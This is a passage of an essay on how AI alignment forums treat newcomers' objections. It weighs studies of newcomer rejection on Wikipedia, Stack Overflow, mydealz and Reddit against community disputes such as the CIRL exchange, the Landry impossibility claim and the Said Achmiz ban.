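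One person in the earlier discussion said their first post got 20 karma, and they didn't think they would have tried again if it had got 3. Another, a confident writer, was glad the forum intimidated them, because otherwise they would have flooded it with rambling posts. Discouragement can therefore be useful when it reaches the right people, but voters can't tell which kind of newcomer they are dealing with.

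### What these accounts can't show

People can be discouraged without leaving. Most of the writers described above were still taking part when they wrote about their discouragement.

| Writer | What they met | What they did next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomer who argued that competition makes alignment impossible | Unnamed replies and downvotes | Announced that they were leaving, after one more post |
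| Newcomer who objected to homework | A page of required reading | Continued the discussion, and the page's writer changed the wording |
| Newcomer who proposed a measure of alignment | Rejection, then a ban | Wrote about it on the EA Forum |
| LessWrong user who wanted reasons for downvotes | Silence, then a link they misread | Revised the post several times |
| EA Forum newcomer who argued that unsafe AI is already here | Downvotes and a five-day wait | Waited and posted again |
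| Anonymous EA Forum member of seven years | Harsh criticism | Had more or less stopped posting |

Only the first and last of these writers reported leaving or nearly leaving. Newcomers may leave more often than this suggests, because people have to care about a forum and stay long enough to complain there. Someone who got one "already considered" reply and left without commenting would appear in none of these accounts. Pinsent's inquiry has the same gap, since its link was on the EA Forum and mainly reached people who still visited it. It also had only 20 respondents. Even if they had been a random sample, a reason given by 5 of them could apply to anywhere between about 9% and 49% of reluctant writers.

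The causes of leaving are also hard to separate. The first newcomer in the table received unnamed replies, but they had also written long, AI-edited essays on a political-sounding subject and received a low score. They still intended to leave after members provided links, and may have lost patience by then or wanted agreement more than sources. Their own explanation is evidence, but people often don't know which of several bad experiences mattered most.

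There is no comparison group either. Many people post on a forum once and never return, whatever reply they get. Suppose 80 of 100 newcomers who receive an "already considered" reply with no source never post again. If 75 of 100 similar newcomers who received a link also stopped, naming the source would have kept only 5 more. The two groups would have to be similar to begin with, and regulars are probably more likely to give the reply without a source to confused or badly written posts, whose writers might have left anyway.

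Neither Pinsent nor any of these writers measured how many people left because of an "already considered" reply. Someone could use the forums' public comments to find newcomers with posts of similar quality who received unnamed or linked replies, and compare how many in each group posted again within, say, six months. To reliably detect a difference as small as 80% versus 75%, they would need about 1,100 newcomers in each group. Researchers have made broadly similar controlled comparisons on Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, where rejections are far more numerous and easier to count.

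## Measured effects of rejection on newcomers to Wikipedia and Stack Overflow

Anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, and anyone else can undo, or "revert", the edit. A newcomer whose first edit is reverted is in much the same position as one whose first forum post gets the reply "we've been over this", because a stranger has judged their contribution and rejected it. Wikipedia keeps a public record of every edit, so researchers can count how many newcomers edit again after a revert.

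### Reverts and leaving

Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl (2011), in *Don't Bite the Newbies*, compared 200,000 reverted Wikipedia edits with 200,000 that were not reverted, each by a different editor and excluding vandalism. In the week after the edit, the comparison group became more active by about 0.3 standard deviations, while the reverted editors became less active by about 0.1. The reverted editors also had about half the odds of still editing eight weeks later. Those who had been on the site for over a year returned to their usual level of activity within two weeks, but those who had joined less than a month earlier took more than four.

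Editors reverted by a fellow beginner recovered within two weeks, but those reverted by someone with more than a year on the site had not recovered after four. Experienced editors may be more discouraging, or they may be better at spotting people who were never going to contribute much. The researchers couldn't tell which. The same doubt applies to their main result, since half-hearted newcomers probably make worse edits and leave sooner whether or not anyone reverts them.

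In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) tried to remove this doubt by judging the newcomers' work themselves. With volunteers, they read the first edits of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, without seeing the dates, and picked out the "desirable" newcomers, who were at least trying to help. They then checked which of them edited again two to six months later.

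| What happened to a desirable newcomer | Odds of still editing, relative to similar newcomers | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Somebody reverted an edit from their first session | 0.61 | 0.43 to 0.85 |
| Somebody deleted an article they had worked on in that session | 0.45 | 0.29 to 0.69 |
| The revert came from a bot or a software tool (on top of the first row) | 0.12 | 0.01 to 0.97 |
| Another editor sent them a message within two months | 1.97 | 1.5 to 2.5 |

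For a newcomer with a 26% chance of staying, a revert with this odds ratio lowers the chance to about 18%. The figure for software tools is very uncertain. The figure for messages probably overstates their benefit, because people who keep editing for two months have more time to receive a message.

The researchers wanted to explain why the number of active editors began to fall in 2007. Between early 2006 and early 2007, the share of desirable newcomers who had an edit reverted rose from 6.1% to 18.2%, and the share who stayed fell from 25.6% to 11.7%. At the odds in the table, the extra reverts would account for only about one percentage point of that fall, or about three if software tools had made all of them. Deleted articles would add to this, but most of the 14-point fall probably had other causes. The researchers' own analysis also found that later newcomers were less likely to stay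 whether or not anybody rejected their work.

Researchers could rate LessWrong newcomers' first posts the same way, with scores and replies hidden, though the raters would probably agree less. On Wikipedia, 93.6% of ratings matched the group's view of whether a newcomer was desirable, but raters agreed much less when distinguishing valuable contributions from well-meant failures. That second distinction is the one that matters for forum posts about AI, and raters would also have to judge whether an argument was sound.

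Wikipedia's impersonal rejections are more like LessWrong's standard notices than like a reply from a regular. Some editors use Huggle, a program for judging and reverting edits as fast as possible. When newcomers responded to a revert on the article's discussion page, Huggle users answered 7% of the time, compared with 56% for people who reverted by hand in 2010. By mid-2008, three-quarters of new users were getting their first message from a bot or a tool. In *Defense Mechanism or Socialization Tactic?*, Geiger, Halfaker and colleagues (2012) tested new wordings of these prewritten messages and found that the wording that suited a newcomer depended on why they had joined. LessWrong's staff could run a similar experiment on their own notices.

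### The editors who stayed

Rejection also seemed to improve the work of people who carried on. After a revert, the chance that others would revert an editor's later work fell by about four percentage points, from a base of 11%. *Don't Bite the Newbies* also measures productivity by the number of words an editor adds and how many later revisions those words survive. By this measure, reverted editors gained more than the others, even counting those who had left. Editors who were already very productive gained less. The paper concludes that reverting was, on the whole, good for Wikipedia.

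This is the best quantitative support for brusque treatment of newcomers, but the reverts may not have caused all of the improvement. Editors are often reverted during a dispute or a bad week, so their next few weeks would look better anyway. Reverted editors also became more cautious. Their edits changed about 75 to 100 fewer words relative to the comparison group, and they removed less of the text that had lasted through many revisions.

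Caution and learning are hard to tell apart here because the researchers measured quality by whether other editors left the words alone. That is a reasonable test for an encyclopedia, but on an alignment forum a newcomer could pass the equivalent test by no longer disagreeing with the regulars. Their posts would get better scores and fewer "already considered" replies, and a researcher who measured quality by score would record an improvement.

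### Friendlier first responses

Some researchers have tested how a warmer reception affects newcomers, rather than studying rejection. The Teahouse is a Wikipedia help space where experienced editors personally answer beginners' questions. *Tea & Sympathy* (Morgan, Bouterse and colleagues, 2013) presented encouraging early findings from a pilot. But evaluations in those years compared invited newcomers who visited with invited newcomers who didn't, and visitors were presumably keener to begin with.

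A later 71-day trial had a randomly chosen control group. Among new editors with at least five edits and no serious warnings, researchers invited 11,674 to the Teahouse and left 3,092 uninvited. They compared everyone in the two groups, whether or not they visited. According to Wikimedia Meta-Wiki's *Teahouse long term new editor retention* (2015), invited newcomers were over 10% more likely to be editing three to four weeks later, and over 10% more likely to make at least five edits between two and six months later. Both results were only just statistically significant (p = 0.048 and 0.031), and three similar comparisons were not significant. Since making five comparisons raises the odds of a chance finding, this evidence was suggestive at best. After a further round of data collection, Morgan and Halfaker (2018) reported in *Evaluating the Impact of the Wikipedia Teahouse on newcomer socialization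 and retention* that invited editors stayed at a higher rate in both the short and the long term, whether or not they had been very active at first.

LessWrong has open threads and a question thread that serve some of the same purpose, but newcomers have to find them. The Wikipedia trial tested an unsolicited invitation sent within about two days of a newcomer joining, so its result is weak evidence about a help space that people find on their own or an invitation sent with a rejection.

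The clearest causal evidence on how strangers respond to a first post comes from a third site, mydealz, a German site where people post bargains and others vote and comment on them. *Behavior Toward Newcomers and Contributions to Online Communities* (Pethig, Hoehle and colleagues, 2025) examines a notice that mydealz introduced in October 2016. The notice appeared above the comment box on each newcomer's first deal and asked readers to help with tips or simply thank the person. The site seems not to have announced it in advance. The study compares 4,952 deals by newcomers with 35,971 by other members, over the 90 days before and after the change.

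Newcomers' first deals received 54% more comments, which were also slightly more positive. Before the notice, 38% of newcomers posted another deal within a year. Afterwards, that share rose by 3.7 percentage points relative to other members (plausible range about 0.6 to 6.8), or roughly one extra returning newcomer in every 27. An older observational study of online groups found that newcomers who got a reply were 12.4 percentage points more likely to post again, over three times as large a difference. Pethig and colleagues suggested that some of the newcomers who got replies were keener from the start and would have come back anyway. The estimates from Wikipedia's reverts may be too large for a similar reason.

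The quality of newcomers' later deals didn't change. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, argued that kinder comments deprived newcomers of useful criticism, citing as evidence that second deals no longer scored higher than first ones. By 2025 the researchers had a better explanation: readers had become more generous to first deals and judged later ones as before. They also found that the comments were nicer but no more informative. Telling newcomers where to find the earlier discussion would be one way to add information, but the researchers didn't test anything like it.

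The study also found that the site's notice had a stronger effect than newcomers announcing their own inexperience. LessWrong marks new accounts, but without asking readers to do anything. A bargain takes a few seconds to judge, and members can easily thank someone for a mediocre one. Commenting usefully on a 3,000-word argument takes much longer, so a notice might well produce a smaller increase in comments on LessWrong.

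Teaching newcomers before they make mistakes has a weaker record. The Community Data Science Collective's *Adventures in onboarding new users on Wikipedia* describes a field experiment that invited 1,751 new editors to play a tutorial game and left 216 uninvited. Only 386 played any of it, and Pethig and colleagues' review of earlier work describes the game as popular but with no discernible effect on how much people contributed. With only 216 people in the comparison group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The low take-up is still relevant to forums that ask people to read a great deal before posting, since roughly four in five invited editors never played a game designed to be fun.

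### Questions closed as duplicates

On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, experienced users can close a question as a duplicate if they decide it repeats an earlier one. Nobody can then add new answers, and a notice at the top links to the earlier question. This is the closest large-scale equivalent of a linked "already considered" reply, so it would be the obvious place to measure whether the link makes a difference to newcomers.

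Nobody seems to have measured how many people ask again after Stack Overflow closes their question as a duplicate, compared with people whose questions were answered or closed for another reason. Researchers have mostly treated duplicates as clutter. *I Know What You Are Searching For* (2022) reviews work linking the growth in duplicates to a decline in the site's quality, because they make answers harder to find and may dilute them, and describes several programs for detecting them. The paper itself uses pairs of duplicate questions, which mean the same thing in different words, to train a program that improves searches. An alignment forum could use repeated objections in a similar way. If a newcomer's version links to the old discussion, the next person who thinks of the problem in those words has a better chance of finding it.

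The company that runs Stack Overflow has given some indirect evidence, though no figures. Stack Overflow (2018) acknowledged that too many people found the site unwelcoming, including newcomers who get downvoted and "don't know why". A year later, Stack Overflow (2019) reported progress in reducing unfriendly comments but said people still felt targeted when there weren't any. It blamed the design of the process for asking and closing questions, which discouraged some people from ever asking again. It also said experienced users felt they were being called unfriendly when they were only trying to help. If the company is right, even a polite closure with a useful link can put people off.

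Closing a post with a link to an earlier answer also works better for programming questions than it would for objections about AI. A programmer can run the linked code and see within minutes whether it solves their problem, and if it doesn't, they have an error message to report. A newcomer sent to an essay on why an AI might resist shutdown can't test its argument this way.

Rejections of newcomers can rise because regulars have become stricter or more hurried, even when the newcomers are no worse. Hand ratings of Wikipedia newcomers showed a real drop in quality between early 2005 and early 2006, when the share rated desirable fell from 92.2% to 79.8%. That share then held fairly steady, but over the next year the proportion of desirable newcomers who had an edit reverted tripled. Long-standing members of both sites have complained that newcomers are getting worse. *From Asking to Answering*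 (2020) describes Stack Overflow veterans' irritation with "help vampires", who ask questions they could have resolved with a little effort, and treats the rising share of unanswered, deleted and moderated questions as a sign of falling quality. The recent surge of AI-written submissions to LessWrong is better evidence of a change in newcomers than rising rejections are, because moderators could see the change in the posts themselves.

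One experiment on Stack Overflow tried to help newcomers before anyone could reject them. Ford, Lustig and colleagues (2018), in *We Don't Do That Here*, offered some novices a private chat with an experienced user while they drafted a question. The mentors suggested clearer titles, asked for missing code, explained what the site didn't cover and told people to delete "thank you", which regulars dislike. They didn't answer the question.

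The offer of mentoring reached 71,068 novices over 33 days, but only 520 entered the chat, and 271 talked to a mentor and went on to post. Of the mentored questions, 25% ended up with a positive score and 25% with a negative one, compared with 18% and 30% for novices who had declined help. The difference was statistically significant, but the novices who chose mentoring may already have been more careful. The researchers measured scores and satisfaction, but not whether people came back. Only 26 novices answered the survey, and some of them asked for an easier way to find duplicate questions.

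A forum could copy this mentoring quite directly by having a member read a newcomer's draft and name the two or three earlier posts it needs to address. The problem would be the time this takes members. Ford and colleagues had 63 mentors for 343 conversations, mostly about titles, formatting and missing details, and advice on a long argument would take longer.

### Posting more after a bad reception

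Some people respond to rejection by posting more. *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) analysed 42 million comments and 140 million votes on CNN, Breitbart, a gaming site and a Korean entertainment site. The study paired people whose comments readers had rated well with people whose comments were of similar quality but had been rated badly. A model given only the text judged the quality. On CNN this gave 35,640 pairs.

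The badly rated writers then posted more often than the well rated ones, and their later comments were worse. They also voted more harshly. Good ratings had little effect. People who received no feedback were the most likely to leave.

If the same were true of alignment forums, downvoting weak newcomers would bring more weak posts, and silence would drive away more people than criticism would. The second effect is more believable than the first. The writers in the CNN pairs had already posted about 600 comments each on average, so they were regulars who had kept posting despite many bad ratings. Their comments averaged about 30 words. The text model was also a rough guide to quality, correlating with readers' actual votes at only 0.22, so some of the pairs may have been poorly matched. But research on Reddit, a site made up of thousands of separate communities, is consistent with the finding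 about silence. In *Home Is Where the Up-Votes Are* (2014), users who received more replies in a community were more likely to take part there again.

In *What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit?*, Dolan (2026) reported on a newer study by Varad Deolankar, Jessica Fong and S. Sriram, who followed 17,525 Reddit users for 61 days. People with unpopular views may both attract downvotes and post a lot, so to isolate the effect of downvotes, the researchers compared similar losses of karma that differed in how noticeable they were. For example, a fall from 101 to 99 is more noticeable than one from 102 to 100. Users with the more noticeable loss posted more afterwards, until they had regained the lost karma. They kept commenting in the communities that had downvoted them. After an emotionally charged comment dropped below zero, they tended to write about the same topic in milder terms.

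This is encouraging for forums that rely on votes, but it probably applies least to newcomers. They have almost no karma to win back, and LessWrong's limits on users with negative karma largely rule out the usual Reddit response of posting more. A downvoted Reddit comment stays on the page, whereas a revert removes the editor's work, which may partly explain why reverted newcomers became less active on Wikipedia while downvoted users became more active on Reddit.

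### Rejection before publication

On all these sites, newcomers' work normally appears first and other people judge it afterwards. LessWrong's moderators check a first post before anyone else can read it, and no study of Wikipedia or Stack Overflow closely matches this. The nearest is *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, in which Hill and Shaw studied 136 wikis that suddenly began to require people to log in before editing. The change kept out a large share of low-quality contributions but also reduced high-quality ones. Creating an account takes a minute, much less time than learning what a forum has already discussed. But the requirement applied to everybody equally, and moderators who read each post should be better at letting good ones through.

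An alignment forum could test its own notices, for example by randomly adding a specific link to half of its rejections, but it would probably have too few newcomers. It would need about 2,700 people in each group to reliably detect a change as large as the one on mydealz, where the share of newcomers who returned rose from 38% to about 42%. In mid-2025, LessWrong was getting perhaps seven or eight new users a day, not counting those who submitted careless AI-written posts. Even if all of them took part, the trial would take about two years.

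## Gatekeeping accusations and the range of views in alignment discussion

The Wikipedia and Stack Overflow studies cover newcomers who leave, but critics who accuse LessWrong of gatekeeping also worry about how these departures affect the remaining members. If the newcomers who leave are mostly those who disagree, those members will hear fewer objections and may mistake that for agreement.

### Whether "read the Sequences" is an insult

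David Gerard, whose RationalWiki article translated the phrase as an obscenity, defended the translation in a LessWrong thread. Gerard wrote that refusing to talk with people until they have got through about a million words of philosophical essays amounts to "an extremely rude dismissal". The polite wording arguably makes the dismissal worse, because the regular seems to be offering help and a newcomer who objects looks ungrateful. The charge is fair when regulars make the reading a condition of answering, but much weaker when they recommend the essays and keep talking.

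One member called the RationalWiki article incorrect and intentionally annoying, but an essay by Anna Salamon supports a better defence of required reading. Zack Davis, a long-standing LessWrong member, quoted it in *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* (2026), and Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, had described it as very important to him when he relaunched LessWrong in 2017. Salamon wanted one place where people could share vocabulary and "build on arguments that have been established in common as probably-valid". This works only if everybody has read the same core texts, so asking newcomers to read them is no ruder than setting a prerequisite for a university course.

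But Salamon also wanted apparent errors that people pointed out to be "taken into account or else replied to". A regular who responds to an objection with "read the Sequences", without saying which essay deals with it, expects the newcomer to do the reading but doesn't give the objection the reply Salamon wanted.

### The comparison with academia

Many people who worked on AI risk early on resented academics for dismissing their ideas without reading them. Critics say the alignment community now treats outsiders the same way. A doctoral student in AI safety made a version of this argument on the EA Forum. The student had read the Sequences, thought they were mostly good, and put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. The student wrote that colleagues avoided academic journals because they found peer review slow and expected reviewers not to understand them. Yet the student's own paper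 on how AI could cause human extinction had passed review.

The same student had published a theorem at a leading AI theory conference. It described an artificial agent that would reach at least human-level intelligence without aiming to kill everyone, provided one of its settings was high enough. The Alignment Forum post about it got 22 upvotes and one comment. The student thought this lack of interest was a mistake that needed explaining, though the most upvoted reply disputed parts of the student's account. Members may have read the theorem and found its assumptions unrealistic, but one comment is too little evidence to know.

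Others think outsiders should expect to pass tests. A LessWrong commenter without a background in computer science believed AI researchers were making critical mistakes but also thought "there are good reasons for these tests and standards". Academics don't have time to puzzle out every blog they come across, and LessWrong regulars could say the same about newcomers' essays.

Defenders of the forums add that academics exclude far more people than LessWrong does. Yudkowsky once wrote that people who grew up in academia don't realise "how strong are the walls of exclusion" protecting their free discussion. As the Alignment Forum's administrator told Hase, the public can also read its discussions, unlike those in most academic fields. This helps newcomers who want to learn, but it does less for those who want an answer, because being able to read a discussion doesn't mean anyone in it will listen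 to them.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an academic who works on AI safety, wrote on Twitter that the LessWrong community seemed "intentionally designed to prevent people with different intellectual commitments" from taking part. He described an economist who posted a theoretical paper there, received only objections to its assumptions, and apparently never worked on alignment again. Habryka asked for a link. Hadfield-Menell declined, to protect the economist's identity, and Habryka guessed that the story was largely misrepresentative. Readers couldn't check either claim, and newcomers have a similar problem when they are told that an idea has been refuted but not which argument refuted it.

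Hadfield-Menell then turned to his own work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a mathematical model in which a robot tries to help a person reach a goal that only the person knows, so it has to infer the goal from what the person does. He meant CIRL as a language for analysing alignment problems. He said that LessWrong members had treated it as a proposed solution and spent more time attacking that idea than understanding what he meant.

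Habryka answered that LessWrong had more than 100 posts and 500 comments on CIRL, and that he had spent over 50 hours on it. Hadfield-Menell's much better-known co-author, Stuart Russell, had promoted CIRL as a solution, so members had reason to criticise it as one. Hadfield-Menell had never posted a correction on the site. He replied that he had explained the idea in person many times, and had stayed off LessWrong after seeing how exhausting it was for people who didn't share the site's beliefs.

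Lawrence Chan, who had worked at the same research centre as Hadfield-Menell, thought that LessWrong members had engaged with CIRL a lot but not very charitably. He guessed that the typical commenter hadn't read the paper. But he also said that academic reviewers understood the distinction between a framework and a solution at an "embarrassingly low" rate, and that some people at the research centre had missed it too. On his account, LessWrong members made the same mistake as academics but were not noticeably worse.

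The 100 posts show that members gave CIRL a great deal of attention, but not that anyone considered Hadfield-Menell's version, which treats it as a tool for analysis. A sound criticism of CIRL as a proposed solution may not apply to that version. Hadfield-Menell's experience is poor evidence of how members would have treated him on the site, because he chose not to post there. He guessed that at least four in five trained researchers who try to engage with the community have similar experiences, but gave no data.

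The exchange ended badly. Habryka wrote, "I am not here to make you feel welcome", which Hadfield-Menell took as an admission. Habryka denied this and said neither of them was there mainly to make the other feel welcome.

### Whether filtering favours one school

A writer whose submission LessWrong had rejected made a more general case against filtering. In the writer's paraphrase, a moderator had said that speculative theories took too long to evaluate and that most similar submissions had been wrong. The writer accepted this rule as reasonable but thought that moderators who applied it would come to confuse unfamiliar ideas with bad ones. They might miss a workable approach to alignment because it "arrived wrapped in unfamiliar language". The writer argued that missing such an idea could be catastrophic, while reading a few dead ends would do little harm.

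This is the wrongful dismissal problem from the invented example of 100 objections, where experts with a good record still dismissed most of the worthwhile ones. But the comparison leaves out how many dead ends there are. On a morning with 30 new users, giving each submission half an hour would take 15 hours. Moderators would have to take that time from something else, quite possibly from other unfamiliar ideas. The writer also asked whether Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which are results about the limits of mathematical proof, would have survived online moderation. They are a poor example because Gödel supplied a proof that other logicians could check.

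The claim that one school dominates goes back at least to *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF* (2019), a LessWrong thread by Wei Dai, a long-standing member. Dai had attended a retreat with many alignment researchers and found that the vast majority posted rarely or never on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. He hadn't had a chance to ask them why, so he listed ten guesses. Several were about reception, such as harsh criticism, downvotes, too little engagement, and the sense of losing a debate when the other person gets more upvotes. Others were about the effort of writing, slow replies, and leaving a public record of being wrong.

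Dai saw that a filter strong enough to stop thick-skinned people from posting poor material would also stop thin-skinned people from posting good material. He suggested experiments such as removing downvotes from the Alignment Forum and being less critical of new users. None of his ten guesses was that researchers disagreed with the forum's assumptions.

Rohin Shah, now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave that as one of his own reasons. He said the audience mostly shared a set of assumptions about AI safety that he didn't. He first called it the viewpoint of MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, and then "viewpoint X", to make clear that he hadn't defined it exactly. He associated it with five habits:

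- concentrating on extremely superintelligent AI
- describing an AI's goals as a utility function, a mathematical rule that scores outcomes
- expecting each idea to connect, by logical steps, to a full solution
- preferring exact precision to methods that tolerate errors
- "security mindset", which roughly means assuming that anything that can go wrong will

Shah disagreed most with the habits concerning utility functions and precision, and thought the other three reasonable in moderation. He was put off mainly by how few people thought as he did. He still felt obliged to reply to criticisms that he expected to rest on assumptions he rejected.

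Shah offered some evidence from a series of posts he had written. Readers gave fewer votes to the chapter that expressed his own view than to most of the chapters meant to lead viewpoint X readers towards it. He also looked at about 20 recent Alignment Forum posts and, leaving out newsletters and a retrospective, classified them all as viewpoint X. That result is striking, but the sample is small, and Shah, who had an interest in the answer, did all the classifying. Two people with different views could repeat the classification on a few hundred posts in a week or so.

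Another participant said the Alignment Forum's member list represented viewpoint X much better than it represented the field. They worried that a closed membership with its own badges and karma created two classes of users, and thought researchers should develop their own taste rather than absorb LessWrong's. They compared the effect of votes to "herding elephants with small electric jolts".

Most of the other replies were about convenience. People found talking quicker and more rewarding than writing, and disliked being expected to polish every comment. Shah estimated that he and a colleague had reached a shared understanding about five times faster by private message than they would have in comments. So many researchers would probably have posted little even if nobody had felt unwelcome. But Shah pointed out that his private exchange would have been almost useless to a newcomer. Whatever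 experts' reasons for arguing in private, newcomers lose access to the argument.

Dai's thread is now more than seven years old. He suggested that LessWrong's staff survey researchers about participation, but nobody seems to have published such a survey, so the current evidence comes from scattered cases. Shah has kept commenting, including on which safety projects suit AI companies and which suit academics, while Hadfield-Menell stays away. In 2025, Habryka reported that when he asked users about the site's culture, more than half the time they gave one of two descriptions. Some praised it for forcing people to get their arguments together, and others said that posting there was unrewarding because commenters tore apart details that didn't matter. The second description closely resembles the first item on Dai's list.

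The balance between schools seems to have changed. By 2024, some people with views similar to viewpoint X were complaining that everyone else ignored them.

### The quarrel over the 2024 post-mortem

In 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote a post-mortem of the field that described almost all alignment research as worthless, with a few exceptions, including a conference called ILIAD. Wentworth treated this judgement as background and said the post was not meant to convince people who disagreed. Researchers whose work was dismissed were therefore in much the same position as a newcomer who is told that an objection has already been dealt with.

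Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had helped organise ILIAD, objected to the post-mortem even though it praised the conference. He shared some of Wentworth's concerns, but wrote that "blanket dismissals feel silly to me". He defended several kinds of mainstream work, including sparse autoencoders, which break down an AI model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret, and debate between AI systems, which is meant to help humans judge their answers. He thought the post would antagonise people and make it harder to win support for the theoretical research that he and Wentworth both valued. He also worried that parts of the community were becoming more set in their contempt for mainstream ideas as the community lost influence.

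Gietelink Oldenziel quoted a colleague, Adam Shai, who believed that researchers who reject the mainstream approach have to either show that it fails or do better. Shai said this advice was partly for himself. He worried about settling into the role of an outsider "who makes no real progress even if they talk about cool stuff".

Another participant asked what someone should do if they had found "major defeaters", meaning problems that will cause any attempt at alignment to fail unless it addresses them. In this scenario, some other researchers partly agree about the problems, and the person has explained them to "tens or hundreds of newcomers", who all carry on with work that ignores them. The participant asked whether the advice was simply to "be less snooty". This is a serious reply to the charge of gatekeeping, because the person had explained the problems many times, without any effect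 that they could see, rather than brushing newcomers off.

An opponent questioned this confidence and said that people in the criticised areas understood the problem very well. The participant replied, "I don't believe you." Having talked to many people in the field and seen what they chose to work on, the participant was confident that most of them didn't understand the defeaters.

A researcher's choice of project is weak evidence of whether they understand a defeater, because somebody who understood it and thought it could be overcome might choose the same project as somebody who had never grasped it. Conversation is better evidence, because a researcher can be asked to state the problem in their own words. Part of the thread did discuss a particular problem. The participant thought that much current research studied AI systems at the wrong level, like trying to learn arithmetic from the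 transistors in a calculator. Somebody objected that an AI which understood the lower level better than people did could exploit it against them. The participant answered that knowing the lower level would not stop such an AI, and that it was better to understand minds well enough to build one that didn't want to exploit people. A newcomer could learn more from this exchange than from either side's opinion of the other.

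Other commenters defended Wentworth's tone. One argued that the mainstream wins by default, so anyone who expects it to end in disaster has to argue against it. Another saw some value in stating harsh truths plainly, but thought Wentworth could have softened the tone without losing much.

LessWrong's staff have sometimes restrained insiders who dismiss rival approaches. In one discussion, a member asked whether "these people", who reasoned about AI by analogy, could be made to read a book on metaphor, and suggested that they weren't clever enough to build anything dangerous. The comment first appeared on the Alignment Forum but was later visible only on LessWrong. A member explained that people in many research programmes see the others as fundamentally flawed, so a forum that hopes to host several programmes can't allow this sort of sniping. The forum also needed places for more careful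 criticism, because pointing out a fundamental flaw is much quicker than persuading somebody that it exists.

### Forrest Landry's impossibility claim

Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist, claimed that people can know with complete certainty that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can never be made safe. Landry's supporters use "AGI" to mean machinery that can do everything needed to maintain itself. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, read one of Landry's essays lightly and wrote that the scientific community would probably consider it "crankery".

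Christiano dismissed the essay, but he gave reasons rather than an "already considered" reply, so anybody who disagreed could answer him point by point. He said that the essay compared its method to famous mathematical results but contained no mathematics, and that it used a term it didn't define and he couldn't find by searching. He also objected that it relied on the difficulty of predicting an AI's long-term effects, when the effects of having a child are just as hard to predict. He said he would be very interested in a real proof of impossibility.

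Remmelt, who coordinates AI Safety Camp, a programme for people new to the field, had come to believe Landry's argument and tried to explain it to others. He saw the reaction as an insider protecting other insiders from a new idea, and listed biases that might explain it, such as a preference for the status quo. He had at first found the argument confusing himself, and parts of a three-hour call with Landry had sounded like "a word salad". He warned that short summaries didn't work and advised people to spend months on the argument.

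An EA Forum commenter replied to Remmelt that people with a neglected discovery would blame their critics' biases, but so would people with a bad argument. The commenter added that experts miss some good ideas if they set the bar for outsiders too high, but if they set it too low, "expert time is squandered submerged in dross". The commenter thought Remmelt could win readers only by explaining the argument, not by arguing for a lower bar.

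Remmelt kept explaining, and more than ten attempts at a summary eventually led to a substantive debate. A critic read about 50 pages of Landry's articles, found them fairly coherent but far too confident, and asked why an AI's failures should build up until everyone died. The critic argued that failures in an automated factory don't build up this way because people and machines notice and correct them. Remmelt replied that factories depend on human workers and a human economy, so any factory that harmed too many people would have to stop. In Remmelt's view, self-maintaining machinery would not face this limit, and people would have to rely entirely on control systems.

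This reply identifies a real difference between factories and AGI, but it doesn't show that control systems must fail, as a proof of impossibility would have to. The critic also thought that people might be able to arrange incentives so that safe AI systems did better than dangerous ones. Landry's work wasn't entirely excluded, since it received a $170,000 grant and Anders Sandberg, a well-known researcher on long-term risks, agreed to help formalise part of it mathematically. Sceptics had good reason to doubt the claim, but the discussion became useful only when both sides discussed a specific step.

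### Banning a persistent questioner

LessWrong's best-known ban was that of Said Achmiz, a regular who had been on the site longer than its current moderators. He was known for asking authors to define a term or give an example, and for saying so when the answer didn't satisfy him. Habryka announced the three-year ban in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025).

Like Sabien, Habryka thought that constant questions are far less work for critics than for authors, and he estimated that a critical comment takes about five times as long to answer as to write. An "already considered" reply with no source puts the extra work on the newcomer instead. Achmiz held that authors are always obliged to answer requests for clarification, and that readers should regard authors who don't as ignorant. Habryka rejected this, but thought that readers who saw an unanswered question would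 still judge the author.

Davis defended Achmiz as someone who wasn't afraid to look foolish by admitting he didn't understand. Davis's main reply to Habryka was that the site can't force people to fix their arguments unless commenters point out mistakes, including ones that authors consider minor.

| Habryka's reason for the ban | Davis's objection |
| --- | --- |
| Achmiz's comments imply that authors have broken a norm and deserve punishment | "Arguing is not a punishment!" |
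| He dismisses authors' explanations as inadequate | Habryka never asks whether they were inadequate |
| Authors come away feeling that many members hate them | One person's questions are no evidence of that |
| Authors can't simply ignore him | Authors could already ban him from their own posts |

The second objection is strong. One of Habryka's examples came from a post by Benjamin Hoffman, who had claimed that an explanation of yeast gave readers enough understanding to make cider from apples. Achmiz pointed to cider-making instructions that warned of poor results from simple methods. His reply may have been irritating, but it was relevant and readers could check it.

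The last objection is weaker. According to Habryka, the staff had encouraged authors to use these bans, and Achmiz responded that authors who did so should face public disapproval. The staff told him to stop and, for three months, limited how often he could comment. He later did it again, calling an author who had banned him a coward. Wei Dai, who had put harsh criticism first among his guesses in 2019, also argued against letting authors ban commenters. Authors therefore had the tool that Davis recommended, but using it risked a public quarrel.

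The ban also shows why the accusation of gatekeeping is hard to settle by counting the people excluded. Habryka banned one person partly to keep authors who would otherwise stop writing, and nobody knows how many such authors there were. He asked people who give up on LessWrong to say so publicly, which would provide some of the missing evidence.

Hoffman's case shows how easily others can misread why someone leaves. The thread under his post was one of Habryka's main examples, and Hoffman had since stopped using the site. In *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?*, he wrote that people were apparently saying in private that his conflict with Achmiz was a major reason he left, which he said was untrue. He found Achmiz annoying and saw little value in his comments, but if there was a personal reason for leaving, he thought it was more likely the moderators' clumsy attempt to mediate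 a different dispute between him and Duncan Sabien.

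## Proposed norms for citing the earlier discussion

The disputes over Landry's proof and Hoffman's cider became easier to judge once somebody pointed to a particular claim. LessWrong members have proposed several norms that would have people do this routinely when they reject an objection, and the site's moderators have set similar expectations for people who raise one. Most of the proposals come from comment threads, and hardly anyone has measured whether they work.

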